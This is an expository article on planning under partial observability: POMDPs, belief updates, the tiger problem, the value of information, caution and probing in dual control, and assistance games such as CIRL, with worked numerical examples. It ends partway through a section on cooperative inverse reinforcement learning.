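# Planning under partial observability as a model of cautious AI behavior

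## What is a partially observable decision problem?

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step without knowing for certain what state the world is in. The agent gets clues, which can be incomplete or wrong. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) gives everyday examples, including treating a patient from a medical history, deciding whether a fussy baby is hungry, and firing at hidden ships in Battleship. Researchers in operations research and control theory developed the model in the 1960s, and AI researchers adopted it in the 1990s. *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents* (Christoffersen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls it the standard model for decisions under uncertainty in robotics and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs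 learn from rewards.

The central idea is to treat the agent's uncertainty as something its actions can change, just as they change the world.

### The fully observable case

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of step-by-step choice in which the agent always sees the current state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build it from four parts:

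- $S$, a finite set of states of the world;
- $A$, a finite set of actions;
- $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- $R(s,a)$, the expected immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the world reached that state. The agent may be unsure what an action will do, but it always knows the present state when it acts.

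The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, either over a fixed number of steps (a finite horizon) or over an endless run. For endless runs, the model includes a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. It multiplies a reward received $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, which keeps the total finite. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance at each step that the run ends.

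A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent might face. In an MDP the current state is all the rule needs. The value of a state, $V^*(s)$, is the discounted reward the agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the states that action can lead to. A computer can calculate these values with a procedure called value iteration. It works backwards, finding the best action with one step left, using the result to find the best action with two steps left, and continuing until the values stop changing.

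### Adding observations

A POMDP is an MDP whose state the agent cannot see. It adds a set $\Omega$ of possible observations and a function $O(s',a,o)$ that gives the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ leads to state $s'$. The full list is $(S, A, T, R, \Omega, O, \gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The agent also starts with a probability for each state.

The usual small example is the tiger problem. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman adapted it from an older puzzle in their paper *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The two states are "tiger left" and "tiger right". The agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. In Kaelbling and colleagues' version, the reward is 10 for finding the prize, −100 for meeting the tiger and −1 for listening.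 Listening doesn't move the tiger, and the agent hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. Opening either door restarts the problem, with the tiger behind a randomly chosen door.

Listening is an ordinary action that carries a penalty and results in a growl. Kaelbling and colleagues emphasize that the model has no separate categories for actions that change the world and actions that gather information, since most actions do some of both. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions also loses time, and one that drives into a wall also learns that the corridor is a dead end.

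### The belief and how it changes

The simplest policy reacts only to the latest observation. This can go very badly, because states that require opposite actions may produce the same observation. The agent could instead remember every action and observation, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With three actions and two observations, there are more than 60 million possible histories after ten steps.

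The way out is for the agent to carry a belief, $b$, which assigns a probability to each state given everything it has done and observed. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum in the numerator is the probability of each new state given the old belief and the action. The factor $O(s',a,o)$ then weights each state by how likely the agent's observation would be in that state. The denominator makes the results add up to 1, and it is also the probability the agent gave to that observation beforehand.

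Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way; a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be in any of the three plain cells, moves east and does not find the goal. Its belief becomes 10% for the first cell and 45% each for the second and the fourth. If it moves east again and still does not find the goal, its belief for the fourth cell rises to about 74%. The agent has learned roughly where it is just from failing to find the goal twice.

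An agent can safely discard its history and keep only its belief. The update formula uses only the old belief, the latest action and the latest observation. Because the process is Markov, the past can affect future states, observations and rewards only through the present state, and the belief already contains everything the history reveals about that state. Two histories that produce the same belief therefore lead to the same prospects under every possible plan, which makes the belief a sufficient statistic for the history. In the tiger problem, for example, an agent that hears growls from the left, right, left and left ends up with exactly the same belief as one that hears only two growls from the left, because a growl on one side cancels a growl on the other.

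The belief has to be the whole distribution, because an agent that keeps only the most likely state cannot tell whether that state's probability is 51% or 97%, and the two may call for different actions. Even the whole distribution is a lossless summary only if the transition probabilities, the observation probabilities and the starting belief are correct.

### An MDP over beliefs

Since the next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the observation, beliefs themselves behave like the states of an MDP, and a fully visible one, because the agent always knows what it believes. This is the belief MDP. Its actions are those of the original problem. Its reward for taking action $a$ at belief $b$ is the average of the original reward, $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$. Its transitions come from the update rule: action $a$ produces observation $o$ with probability $\Pr(o \mid a,b)$, and the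 belief then moves to the updated one, written here $b_{a,o}$. The Bellman equation carries over:

$$V^*(b) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid a,b)\, V^*(b_{a,o}) \Big]$$

An optimal policy for the belief MDP, together with a correct belief update, is optimal for the original POMDP. Belief-space planning means choosing actions in this way, by how they change both the world and the agent's future beliefs. The second term of the equation includes the benefit of information, since an action with no immediate reward can still be the best one if it leads to beliefs from which the agent can choose well. The expected gain from learning something before choosing is called the value of information.

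Cassandra and colleagues explain why this agent is not rewarded simply for believing that things are going well, as it may appear to be. The update rule determines what the agent believes, so it cannot choose a more pleasant belief. If the model is correct, the average reward under the belief equals the true expected reward.

After the conversion, even a problem that started with two states has infinitely many, because each belief is now a state and there is one belief for every probability between 0 and 1. A computer can no longer list the states in a table, so finding the best plan is far harder than in an ordinary MDP.

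### The shape of the value function

Exact solutions are possible because the value function over beliefs has a simple shape when the horizon is finite. A complete plan for the remaining $t$ steps specifies a first action, then a next action for each observation that might follow, and so on until the last step. Kaelbling and colleagues call this a policy tree. If the true state were known to be $s$, a given tree $p$ would have an expected reward of $\alpha_p(s)$. The agent does not know $s$, so it values the tree at the average $\sum_s b(s)\,\alpha_p(s)$, which is a linear function of the belief $b$ and a straight line when there are two states.

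The agent may pick whichever tree is best for its belief, so

$$V_t(b) = \max_p \sum_s b(s)\,\alpha_p(s)$$

and the value function is the upper edge of a finite collection of straight lines (flat planes, when there are more states). Such an edge consists of straight pieces and bends only upwards, which is what "piecewise linear and convex" means.

In the tiger problem with one step left, there are three trees, one per action. Let $x$ be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right door is worth $110x - 100$, opening the left door is worth $10 - 110x$, and listening is always worth $-1$. The upper edge of these three lines starts at 10 where $x = 0$, falls to $-1$ at $x = 0.1$, stays flat until $x = 0.9$, and rises back to 10 at $x = 1$. With two steps left there are 27 trees (three first actions, and three choices after each of the two growls), but only five are best for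 some value of $x$. With four steps left there are more than 14 million trees. An algorithm can discard the trees that are never best, and the number that remain largely determines whether the problem is manageable.

Convexity also has an intuitive explanation. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the agent starts from belief $b_1$ or $b_2$. An agent that sees the result can use the best tree for each belief, while one that doesn't must use a single tree for both, which can't do better on average. So the value at the belief halfway between $b_1$ and $b_2$ is at most the average of their values. Value therefore tends to be higher near the corners of belief space, where the agent is nearly certain, than in the middle.

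Over an infinite horizon, the value function remains convex but may have infinitely many pieces. The value function for a long enough finite horizon approximates it as closely as desired.

### Solving the tiger problem

At even odds, opening a door gives 10 half the time and $-100$ the other half, an average of $-45$. Listening gives $-1$, so the agent listens. From then on, its choice depends only on the lead, which is how many more growls have come from one side than from the other.

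| Lead | Probability that the tiger is on that side | Expected reward for opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | −6.5 |
| 2 | 97.0% | +6.7 |
| 3 | 99.5% | +9.4 |

After one growl, the agent is 85% sure which door is safe, but opening that door still has a negative expected reward. The penalty for finding the tiger is ten times the reward for finding the prize, so the agent must be more than about 91% sure that a door is safe before opening it has a positive expected reward. A second growl from the same side raises the agent's confidence above that threshold.

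The optimal plan depends on how many steps are left. With two steps to go, the optimal plan in Kaelbling and colleagues' tiger problem begins by listening at every belief, even when the agent is almost certain where the tiger is. If the agent opens a door first, the tiger's position resets. The agent then has no idea where the tiger is and can do no better than listen on its last step. It may as well listen first and open a door afterwards, when it knows more. The same holds with three steps to go. Opening a door immediately is the best choice for some beliefs only when four or more steps are left.

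In the endless, discounted game, the solution is to listen until one side has growled two more times than the other, then open the door on the other side. An agent can follow this rule with a counter that runs from $-2$ to $2$, without computing probabilities while it plays.

The agent does better to open a door at a lead of two growls than to wait for a lead of three, because the game repeats and every extra listen delays the next prize. Waiting for three raises the expected value of opening a door from 6.7 to 9.4, but it takes about 4.2 listens on average instead of 2.7. If the game ended after a single door, waiting for three would be better, with an expected total of about 5.2 against 4.0 after subtracting the penalties for listening. In the repeated game, the agent that waits for two averages about 1.08 per step, and the agent that waits for three about 0.98. Discounting also favors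 stopping at two.

How much the agent should listen depends on the penalty for opening the tiger's door and the accuracy of its hearing. When Cassandra and colleagues reduced the penalty, the optimal agent listened only once before choosing a door, and when they reduced it further, the agent did not listen at all. The agent should listen more when its hearing is less reliable. At 65% accuracy, two growls from the same side leave it only about 78% sure where the tiger is, and Kaelbling and colleagues found that it should wait until it has heard five more growls from one side than from the other.

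### Where the model came from

Monahan's *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (1982) traces the control of random processes with incomplete state information to Shiryaev and Dynkin, and credits Drake with the first explicit POMDP. Later authors usually cite Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965) as the starting point, and Cassandra and colleagues attribute to it the result that the belief MDP is Markov. Its sequel, *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information II* (1969), dealt with convexity. Smallwood and Sondik's *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973) proved that the finite-horizon value function is piecewise linear and convex, and used this result to develop an algorithm, with machine maintenance as the example. For years the applications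 were similar, such as deciding when to inspect or replace a machine whose wear is hidden, or when to audit a set of accounts. In the 1990s, Kaelbling and colleagues recast the theory for AI as a way to plan for robots with unreliable sensors, and added a faster exact algorithm.

### Two kinds of hidden fact

The hidden state can include any fact that affects rewards or what happens next, not just a location or the position of a tiger. That fact may stay fixed for the whole run. Two kinds of hidden fact each have a large literature.

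The hidden fact can be the objective. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines an assistance game as one in which a human and an AI assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function whose parameters, $\theta$, only the human knows at the start. In a coding task, $\theta$ might be a set of tests that the finished program should pass. Once the human's way of behaving is fixed, the assistant faces an ordinary single-agent POMDP, called the assistance POMDP. Its state is the visible situation together with $\theta$, and the human's actions are the assistant's clues about $\theta$. The belief over goals plays the same role as the belief over tiger positions above. It is a sufficient statistic for the assistant's decisions (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*).

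The hidden fact can also be the environment's transition probabilities. Monahan kept such problems separate from POMDPs because a POMDP assumes that everything about the process is known except the current state. The distinction disappears if uncertainty about the dynamics is treated as uncertainty about the state of a larger problem, the Bayes-adaptive MDP, as Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) describe in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*. The agent sees its current state but does not know the transition probabilities, so it holds a belief over them and updates that belief after every transition. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the corresponding Bellman equation, in which value depends on both the visible state and this belief. The agent learns from the results of its own actions, without clues from a human.

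## Why does uncertainty make an optimal planner careful?

An optimal planner often behaves carefully when it is uncertain. In the tiger problem, for example, it listens before opening a door. The Bellman equation does not reward caution itself. The planner is risk-neutral, meaning that it maximizes expected reward regardless of how widely the rewards vary. Its caution has several causes, which depend on different features of the problem.

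### Four kinds of careful behavior

Imagine a doctor whose patient has either infection A or infection B. Each infection has a strong drug that cures it but harms a patient with the other infection. A mild drug helps a little in both cases.

| | Patient has A | Patient has B | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong drug for A | +10 | −20 | −5 |
| Strong drug for B | −20 | +10 | −5 |
| Mild drug | +2 | +2 | +2 |

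When the two infections are equally likely, the doctor should prescribe the mild drug, although a doctor who knew which infection the patient had never would. Prescribing it hedges between the hypotheses. The best action under uncertainty can be one that isn't best under any single hypothesis.

The doctor may also be able to gather information first. A perfect test would raise the expected reward from 2 to 10, so it is worth taking if testing reduces the reward by less than 8. A test that is right 90% of the time leaves the doctor 90% sure which infection the patient has. The matching strong drug then has an expected reward of 7, so the test is worth 5.

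Keeping options open is different, because the information may arrive whatever the doctor does. Suppose the symptoms already make infection A 80% likely, and the laboratory will report the answer tomorrow. Giving the strong drug for A today is worth 4, more than the mild drug. But if a day's delay lowers the value of treatment by only 1 and the doctor cannot undo a strong drug, waiting is worth 9. So the doctor waits, which keeps both strong drugs available until the result arrives.

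Finally, when the size of an action can vary, as with a dose, an uncertain planner may choose a smaller action, even if it will never learn anything more.

### Why free information never hurts

Free information cannot lower an agent's expected reward, because the value function $V(b)$ is convex. Suppose the agent can see an observation $o$ before it chooses. Its belief will move to $b_o$ with probability $\Pr(o)$, and Bayes' rule guarantees that the possible new beliefs average out to the present one, $b = \sum_o \Pr(o)\, b_o$. For a convex function, the average of the values at several points is at least the value at their average, so

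$$\sum_o \Pr(o)\, V(b_o) \;\ge\; V\Big(\sum_o \Pr(o)\, b_o\Big) = V(b)$$

The left side is the expected reward of looking first, and the right side is the expected reward of choosing now. The difference is the value of information, which cannot be negative because an agent that has looked can still do whatever it would have done without looking. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) relies on the same convexity argument.

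An observation has no value when none of its possible results would change the choice. A test that is right only 70% of the time is worthless to the doctor, because a strong drug would still be worth only 1 on average after the result, less than the mild drug. Two independent tests of this kind are worth 1.94 together, because the doctor is about 84% sure if they agree. A planner that considers only one test at a time would miss this.

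I. J. Good published a proof in 1967, and philosophers call the result Good's theorem. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. The statistician David Blackwell had meanwhile proved a more general result, which *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. One source of information is at least as good as another for every Bayesian decision-maker, whatever their prior and stakes, exactly when the other is a noisier version of it. The 90% test is better than the 70% test in this sense because a doctor could imitate the 70% test by reversing a random quarter of the 90% test's results. Good's theorem is the case in which the alternative is no information at all. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment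 from One Quantity* (2026) proves a version for sequential decisions, in which the agent ranks actions by their long-run value.

Ahmed and Salow examine the proof's assumptions in *Don't Look Now*. Looking must have no drawbacks of its own, such as lost time or missed opportunities, and it must not affect how well any available action would turn out. The agent must update by Bayes' rule and then maximize expected reward. The things it might learn must form a partition, meaning exactly one of them is true.

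The theorem can fail without these assumptions. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and can first find out who the villain is. The information is free, but it spoils the novel. Ahmed and Salow's example is a glance at an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of 60 directions. If the hand is at 53, the glance shows only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the viewer bets on "even" and loses. The viewer would lose in the same way at every other position, so a viewer who knows this in advance should refuse to look. The sets of positions that different glances leave open overlap, so they are not a partition. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers dispute this account of what a glance teaches. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) shows that ignoring information can also be better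 for an agent that represents its uncertainty by a set of probability distributions instead of one.

A POMDP agent meets most of these conditions by construction. It holds a single belief, receives exactly one observation at a time, knows which one it received, and updates by Bayes' rule. Observing usually lowers its reward, but the Bellman equation accounts for that loss. The guarantee holds only on average, under the agent's own probabilities, so a particular observation can still mislead it. It also applies only to an agent acting alone, since two agents who respond to each other can do worse when one of them learns more.

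### Caution and probing in control theory

Control theorists ran into the same problem when they designed controllers for machines with unknown properties. According to Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, Feldbaum saw in 1960 and 1961 that such a controller must both direct the machine toward the target and disturb it to find out how it responds. Feldbaum called this dual control. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, say that machine learning researchers now call the same idea Bayesian reinforcement learning. The controller treats the unknown parameters as part of the hidden state, as in the Bayes-adaptive MDP.

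"Caution" and "probing" are technical terms in this field. In *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) split the expected cost of an action into three parts. The first is the cost if there were no uncertainty. The second, the caution term, covers uncertainty that the present action cannot reduce, though the action affects how much harm that uncertainty does. The third, the probing term, covers uncertainty that will remain when the controller makes later decisions, and the present action can reduce this uncertainty.

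A small example shows where caution comes from. A controller chooses an input $u$, and the output is

$$y = bu + e$$

where $e$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The gain $b$, which is how strongly the output responds, is unknown. The controller's belief about it has mean $m$ and variance $P$. The controller wants the output to hit a target $r$, and its cost is the squared error. The expected cost is

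$$E[(y-r)^2] = (mu - r)^2 + Pu^2 + \sigma^2$$

The first term is the error the controller would expect if the gain were exactly $m$. The second comes from not knowing the gain, and it grows with the square of the input, because a large input multiplies any mistake about $b$. Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $m(mu-r) + Pu = 0$, so the best input is

$$u = \frac{rm}{m^2 + P}$$

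A controller that ignored its uncertainty would use $u = r/m$. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence, because it treats the estimate as if it were certain. With $m = 1$ and $r = 10$, the two rules compare as follows (leaving out the noise, which adds the same amount everywhere):

| Variance $P$ | Cautious input | Its expected cost | Expected cost of input 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
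| 0.25 | 8 | 20 | 25 |
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 100 |

At $P = 1$ the cautious controller aims for an output of 5 when the target is 10, which halves its expected loss. In *Adaptive Control*, Åström (1987) derives the same kind of rule for a system that accumulates its inputs, and writes that the controller "hedges and uses lower gain when the estimates are uncertain".

The noise variance $\sigma^2$ does not appear in the formula for $u$, so random disturbances alone do not make this controller cautious. More generally, certainty equivalence is optimal when the system is linear with known parameters, the cost is quadratic, and the controller's actions cannot affect the accuracy of its future state estimates. Bar-Shalom and Tse proved this in the 1970s. They also claimed the converse, but Corva reports that Derpich and Yüksel later found a flaw in their proof of it and gave a counterexample.

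Economists know the same result from Brainard's *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967). A central bank that is unsure about future shocks to the economy, but sure of its interest rate's effect, should act as if the expected shocks were certain. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, explains that this changes if the bank is unsure about the effect of the interest rate itself. An earlier Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), quotes the central banker Alan Blinder's version of the rule, which is to work out the right response while ignoring uncertainty "and then do less".

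### The turn-off phenomenon

The cautious formula considers only the next output. If the controller has to act again, its input also determines how much it learns. When its belief about the gain is Gaussian, the variance after one observation is

$$P' = \frac{P\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + u^2P}$$

When $P = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 25$, an input of 10 reduces the variance to 0.2, and the cautious input of 5 reduces it to 0.5. With an input of zero, the controller learns nothing and the variance stays at 1.

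A very uncertain controller therefore barely acts, so it learns little and stays uncertain. If $P = 100$, the cautious input is only about 0.1, and the variance falls from 100 to about 96. If the gain also drifts over time, adding 4 to the variance between steps, the variance returns to about 100. Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon, a name used at least since Wittenmark's report *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971). Ritschel (2026), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, recommends cautious controllers only for systems whose parameters are constant or nearly so.

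Turn-off is a failure of short-sighted planning. The cautious input is optimal for the controller's last action, because it can't use anything it learns from that action. If at least one more action remains, a planner that looks ahead also counts the benefit of learning when choosing its input.

### When uncertainty makes an agent bolder

Bar-Shalom and Tse compared controllers on a two-step problem. The output drifts upward on its own, the controller tries to hold it near zero, and large inputs add to the cost. In one case the controller's estimate of the gain is zero with variance 0.5, so it does not know whether a positive input will raise or lower the output. The certainty-equivalent and cautious controllers both start with an input of zero, and their average cost is 24.10. The best first input is 1.67, which reduces the average cost by about 27%, to 17.60. The controller expects this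 input to have no effect on the output on average, but uses it to learn which way the system responds so that it can choose a good second input.

In another case the first output does not count toward the cost, so experimenting adds little to it. A certainty-equivalent planner, which treats its estimate as the truth, chooses a first input of 0.34. The optimal planner accounts for its uncertainty and chooses 0.85, more than twice as much. Caution was still more common, as the optimal first input was smaller than the certainty-equivalent one in the other five of the seven cases.

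The prospect of learning can also make the first action weaker. *Linear Decision with Experimentation* (MacRae, 1972) found this with an approximate solution to a similar problem over four periods. In one setting, the first input was 7.0 under certainty equivalence, 4.0 under a rule that allowed for uncertainty but not for learning, and 3.1 under a rule that allowed for both. MacRae's explanation is that the controller will know more later even without experimenting, so it can do little now and make up for it once it knows what its actions do. The doctor waits for the laboratory for the same reason. When MacRae raised the initial variance from 0.5 to 2, the result reversed, and the learning rule acted more strongly (1.9 against 1.6) because the greater uncertainty made an early experiment worthwhile.

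Åström found a similar pattern in numerical solutions for the accumulating system. When the output is far from its target, the optimal controller acts much like the cautious one. When the output is only moderately off target and the gain estimate is poor, the optimal controller acts more strongly than either the cautious or the certainty-equivalent one. In a simulation where the gain slowly passed through zero and changed sign, the optimal controller alternated between caution and probing.

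### Rewarding information directly

In all of these examples, information is useful to the agent only because it leads to better choices later. MacRae says explicitly that learning has no value for its own sake in such problems. Because optimal dual control is usually too hard to compute, engineers often use simpler methods. Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, describes controllers that start from the cautious rule and add probing, for example through an extra term in the objective function. *Dual-control based approach to batch process operation under uncertainty* (2019) calls a method explicit if the designer adds such a term, and implicit if probing results only from its effect on later performance. The implicit method takes more computation, but the designer doesn't have to decide in advance how much information is worth.

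That decision matters a great deal. In the example with $m = 1$, $r = 10$ and $P = 0.25$, let the noise variance be 1 and give the controller a bonus of $w$ times $P/P'$, the factor by which an observation shrinks its variance. The best input becomes

$$u = \frac{rm}{m^2 + (1-w)P}$$

With $w = 0$ the controller is cautious and chooses 8. With $w = 1$ the bonus exactly cancels the caution and it chooses 10, and with $w = 2$ it chooses about 13.3. Ritschel gives a family of controllers that goes through the same three stages as the weight on information rises. At $w = 5$ the formula no longer applies, because a larger input always scores better and the controller would increase the input without limit to learn about the system.

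Researchers who work on POMDPs call a bonus of this kind a belief-dependent reward. Dagan, Becker and Sunberg (2025), in *Resolving Multiple-Dynamic Model Uncertainty in Hypothesis-Driven Belief-MDPs*, write the total reward as

$$\rho(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \varrho(b,a)$$

where the added term $\varrho$ depends on the belief itself, for example on its entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. They argue that an ordinary reward, which depends only on the state, cannot motivate an agent to gather information. That is too strong, since the tiger agent has an ordinary reward and still pays to listen. Barenboim and Indelman (2022), in *Adaptive Information Belief Space Planning*, make a narrower claim: ordinary rewards are not enough when knowledge is itself the goal, as when a robot's whole task is to work out where it is. Dagan and colleagues' own example fits this description.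 A drone begins to behave strangely during an inspection, and its operator wants to know whether a rotor has failed, even if the answer would not change the rest of the flight.

Outside such cases, a belief-dependent reward can lead an agent to gather information that doesn't affect its decision. The doctor's 70% accurate test reduces the entropy of the belief from 1 bit to about 0.88 bits, so an agent with a large enough bonus for reducing entropy would pay for the test and then prescribe the mild drug whatever the result.

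A reward for information may also make no difference. Active inference, for example, is a theory of behavior that puts expected information gain directly into the objective. But Corva describes linear systems with constant sensor noise in which every action yields the same amount of information, so the information term cannot favor any of them. If the sensor gets worse with distance, the amounts differ, and in Corva's example staying put yields about three times as much information as moving two units away.

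### When an uncertain planner is careful

Careful behavior requires large mistakes to be disproportionately bad. If the wrong strong drug were worth 8 instead of −20, the doctor would prescribe either one at once for an average of 9, and even a perfect test would be worth only 1. The controller is cautious because its penalty is the square of the error, so one large miss is penalized more than several small ones adding up to the same total. If its reward rose in proportion to the output, only the average gain would matter and $P$ would drop out. The stakes also determine which action is careful. If the mild drug did nothing and an untreated infection were worth −30, the doctor should gamble on a strong drug at even odds.

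Gathering information makes sense only if the observations are informative enough for the stakes. With the original numbers, the doctor must be more than about 73% sure before a strong drug beats the mild one. If the wrong drug were worth −100, the threshold would be about 93%, and a single test with 90% accuracy would be worthless because it could not meet that threshold. Higher stakes can therefore lead to less investigation, because the planner hedges when the available evidence could not change its decision.

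The planner also needs time to use what it learns. The 90% test is worth 5 in the original problem, so if waiting for the result lowers the value of the patient's outcome by 6, the doctor should prescribe the mild drug immediately. Hedging and weak action do not require time to learn. With a single decision left and nothing more to learn, the doctor still chooses the mild drug, and the controller with $P = 0.25$ still chooses 8 instead of 10.

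## What changes when the hidden fact is what people want?

Unlike the doctor and the controller, an assistant often doesn't know what counts as success, because it has to discover what the person it works for wants. Its evidence comes from that person, who may choose what to do partly to inform the assistant.

### From hidden goals to assistance games

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) introduced the hidden-goal MDP. A person starts each episode by choosing a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant can always choose to do nothing. The model also includes a probability for each goal and a policy for the person, not necessarily a good one, which gives the chance of each action in each state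 under each goal.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the person as a second decision-maker. It builds on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behavior, usually by assuming that the behavior is optimal. The paper identifies two problems with that method. A robot that adopted the inferred reward as its own would watch someone make coffee and then try to get coffee for itself. An efficient demonstration also teaches poorly, because it doesn't show where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot gets too hot.

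Their game has these parts:

- $S$, the states of the world, which both players see;
- $A^H$ and $A^R$, the actions of the human and of the assistant;
- $T(s' \mid s,a^H,a^R)$, the probability of the next state given both actions;
- $\Theta$, the possible reward parameters, and $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, the reward that both players share;
- $P_0(s_0,\theta)$, the starting probabilities, and the discount factor $\gamma$.

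The human learns $\theta$ at the start, and it never changes. At each step both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The assistant's policy may depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, which could reveal $\theta$. The reward function has no term for teaching or learning. Both happen only because the assistant can increase the shared reward more when it knows $\theta$.

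This is an assistance game in which both players see the whole state of the world. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, uses "assistance game" more broadly, to include games in which either player may see only part of the state.

### Treating the human as part of the environment

If the human follows a fixed policy $\pi^H(a^H \mid s,\theta)$, the game reduces to the assistance POMDP, and each human action changes the assistant's belief over $\theta$ by Bayes' rule:

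$$b'(\theta) = \frac{\pi^H(a^H \mid s,\theta)\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi^H(a^H \mid s,\theta')\, b(\theta')}$$

The policy $\pi^H$ is the human model, and it has the same role as hearing accuracy in the tiger problem. Without a human model, the assistant can't learn anything from what the human does.

Fern and colleagues expected that an assistant could often learn a person's goal without special effort, because people soon reveal their goals by pursuing them. Someone who opens the "Taxes" folder is probably not looking for holiday photos. Their model allows the assistant to ask questions, but in their experiments it asked none. It inferred goals from what people did and planned ahead little or not at all. Even so, the assistants substantially reduced the work people had to do in two game-like tasks, and did well against a hand-designed tool at predicting which folder a computer user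 wanted.

### Delete or archive?

Suppose an assistant is clearing out a folder, and the user wants the files either deleted or archived, but the assistant doesn't know which. Doing what the user wants is worth 10. Deleting files the user wanted archived is worth −100. Archiving files the user wanted deleted is worth 2, because it still tidies the folder. The assistant can also ask, which subtracts 1 and always gets a true answer, so asking and then doing what the user wants is worth 9.

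If $p$ is the probability that the user wants deletion, deleting is worth $110p - 100$ and archiving is worth $10 - 8p$.

| Probability that the user wants deletion | Delete | Archive | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −94.5 | 9.6 | 9 |
| 60% | −34 | 5.2 | 9 |
| 95% | 4.5 | 2.4 | 9 |
| 99.5% | 9.45 | 2.04 | 9 |

The assistant should delete without asking only when $110p - 100 > 9$, which means it must be more than about 99.1% sure. It should archive without asking when $p$ is below 12.5%. The range in which it should ask is lopsided because a mistaken archive does little harm.

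If the user can't be reached, the assistant must choose between deleting and archiving. Deleting is better when $118p > 110$, or when $p$ is above about 93.2%. Otherwise the assistant archives. So losing the ability to ask makes it more cautious at some beliefs and less cautious at others. It would have asked at both 60% and 95%, but now it archives at 60% and deletes at 95%, accepting a one in 20 chance of destroying files that the user wanted.

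The cost of asking matters too. If interrupting the user cost more than about 7.5, the assistant would never ask, however uncertain it was.

The assistant can also learn by watching the user. Suppose that users who want the folder deleted would delete any given similar file themselves 80% of the time, and that users who want it archived would do so 10% of the time. Each deletion the assistant sees then multiplies the odds that the user wants the folder deleted by 8. An assistant that starts at even odds is 88.9% sure after one deletion, 98.5% sure after two and 99.8% sure after three. After two it still asks the user, if asking is possible, and after three it deletes the folder without asking. If users who want the folder archived would actually delete a similar file 40% of the time, the true probability after three deletions is only 88.9%, and deleting the folder loses 2.2 on average.

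### Planning for both players

A fixed human policy leaves out people who adapt to the assistant. Someone who knows the assistant is watching may act differently to be understood, and their best action depends on how the assistant will interpret it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore looked for the best pair of policies, one for the person and one for the assistant. They imagined a coordinator who sees everything that the person and the assistant both see, but not $\theta$, and who instructs them both.

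The right action for the human depends on $\theta$, which the coordinator can't see, so the coordinator gives the human a rule, $\delta: \Theta \to A^H$, with one action for each possible $\theta$. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) gives a cooking example in which the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. The coordinator might tell the human to "prepare bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup" and tell the robot to "prepare bread". It then sees which ingredient the human prepares and updates its belief about which recipe the human wants.

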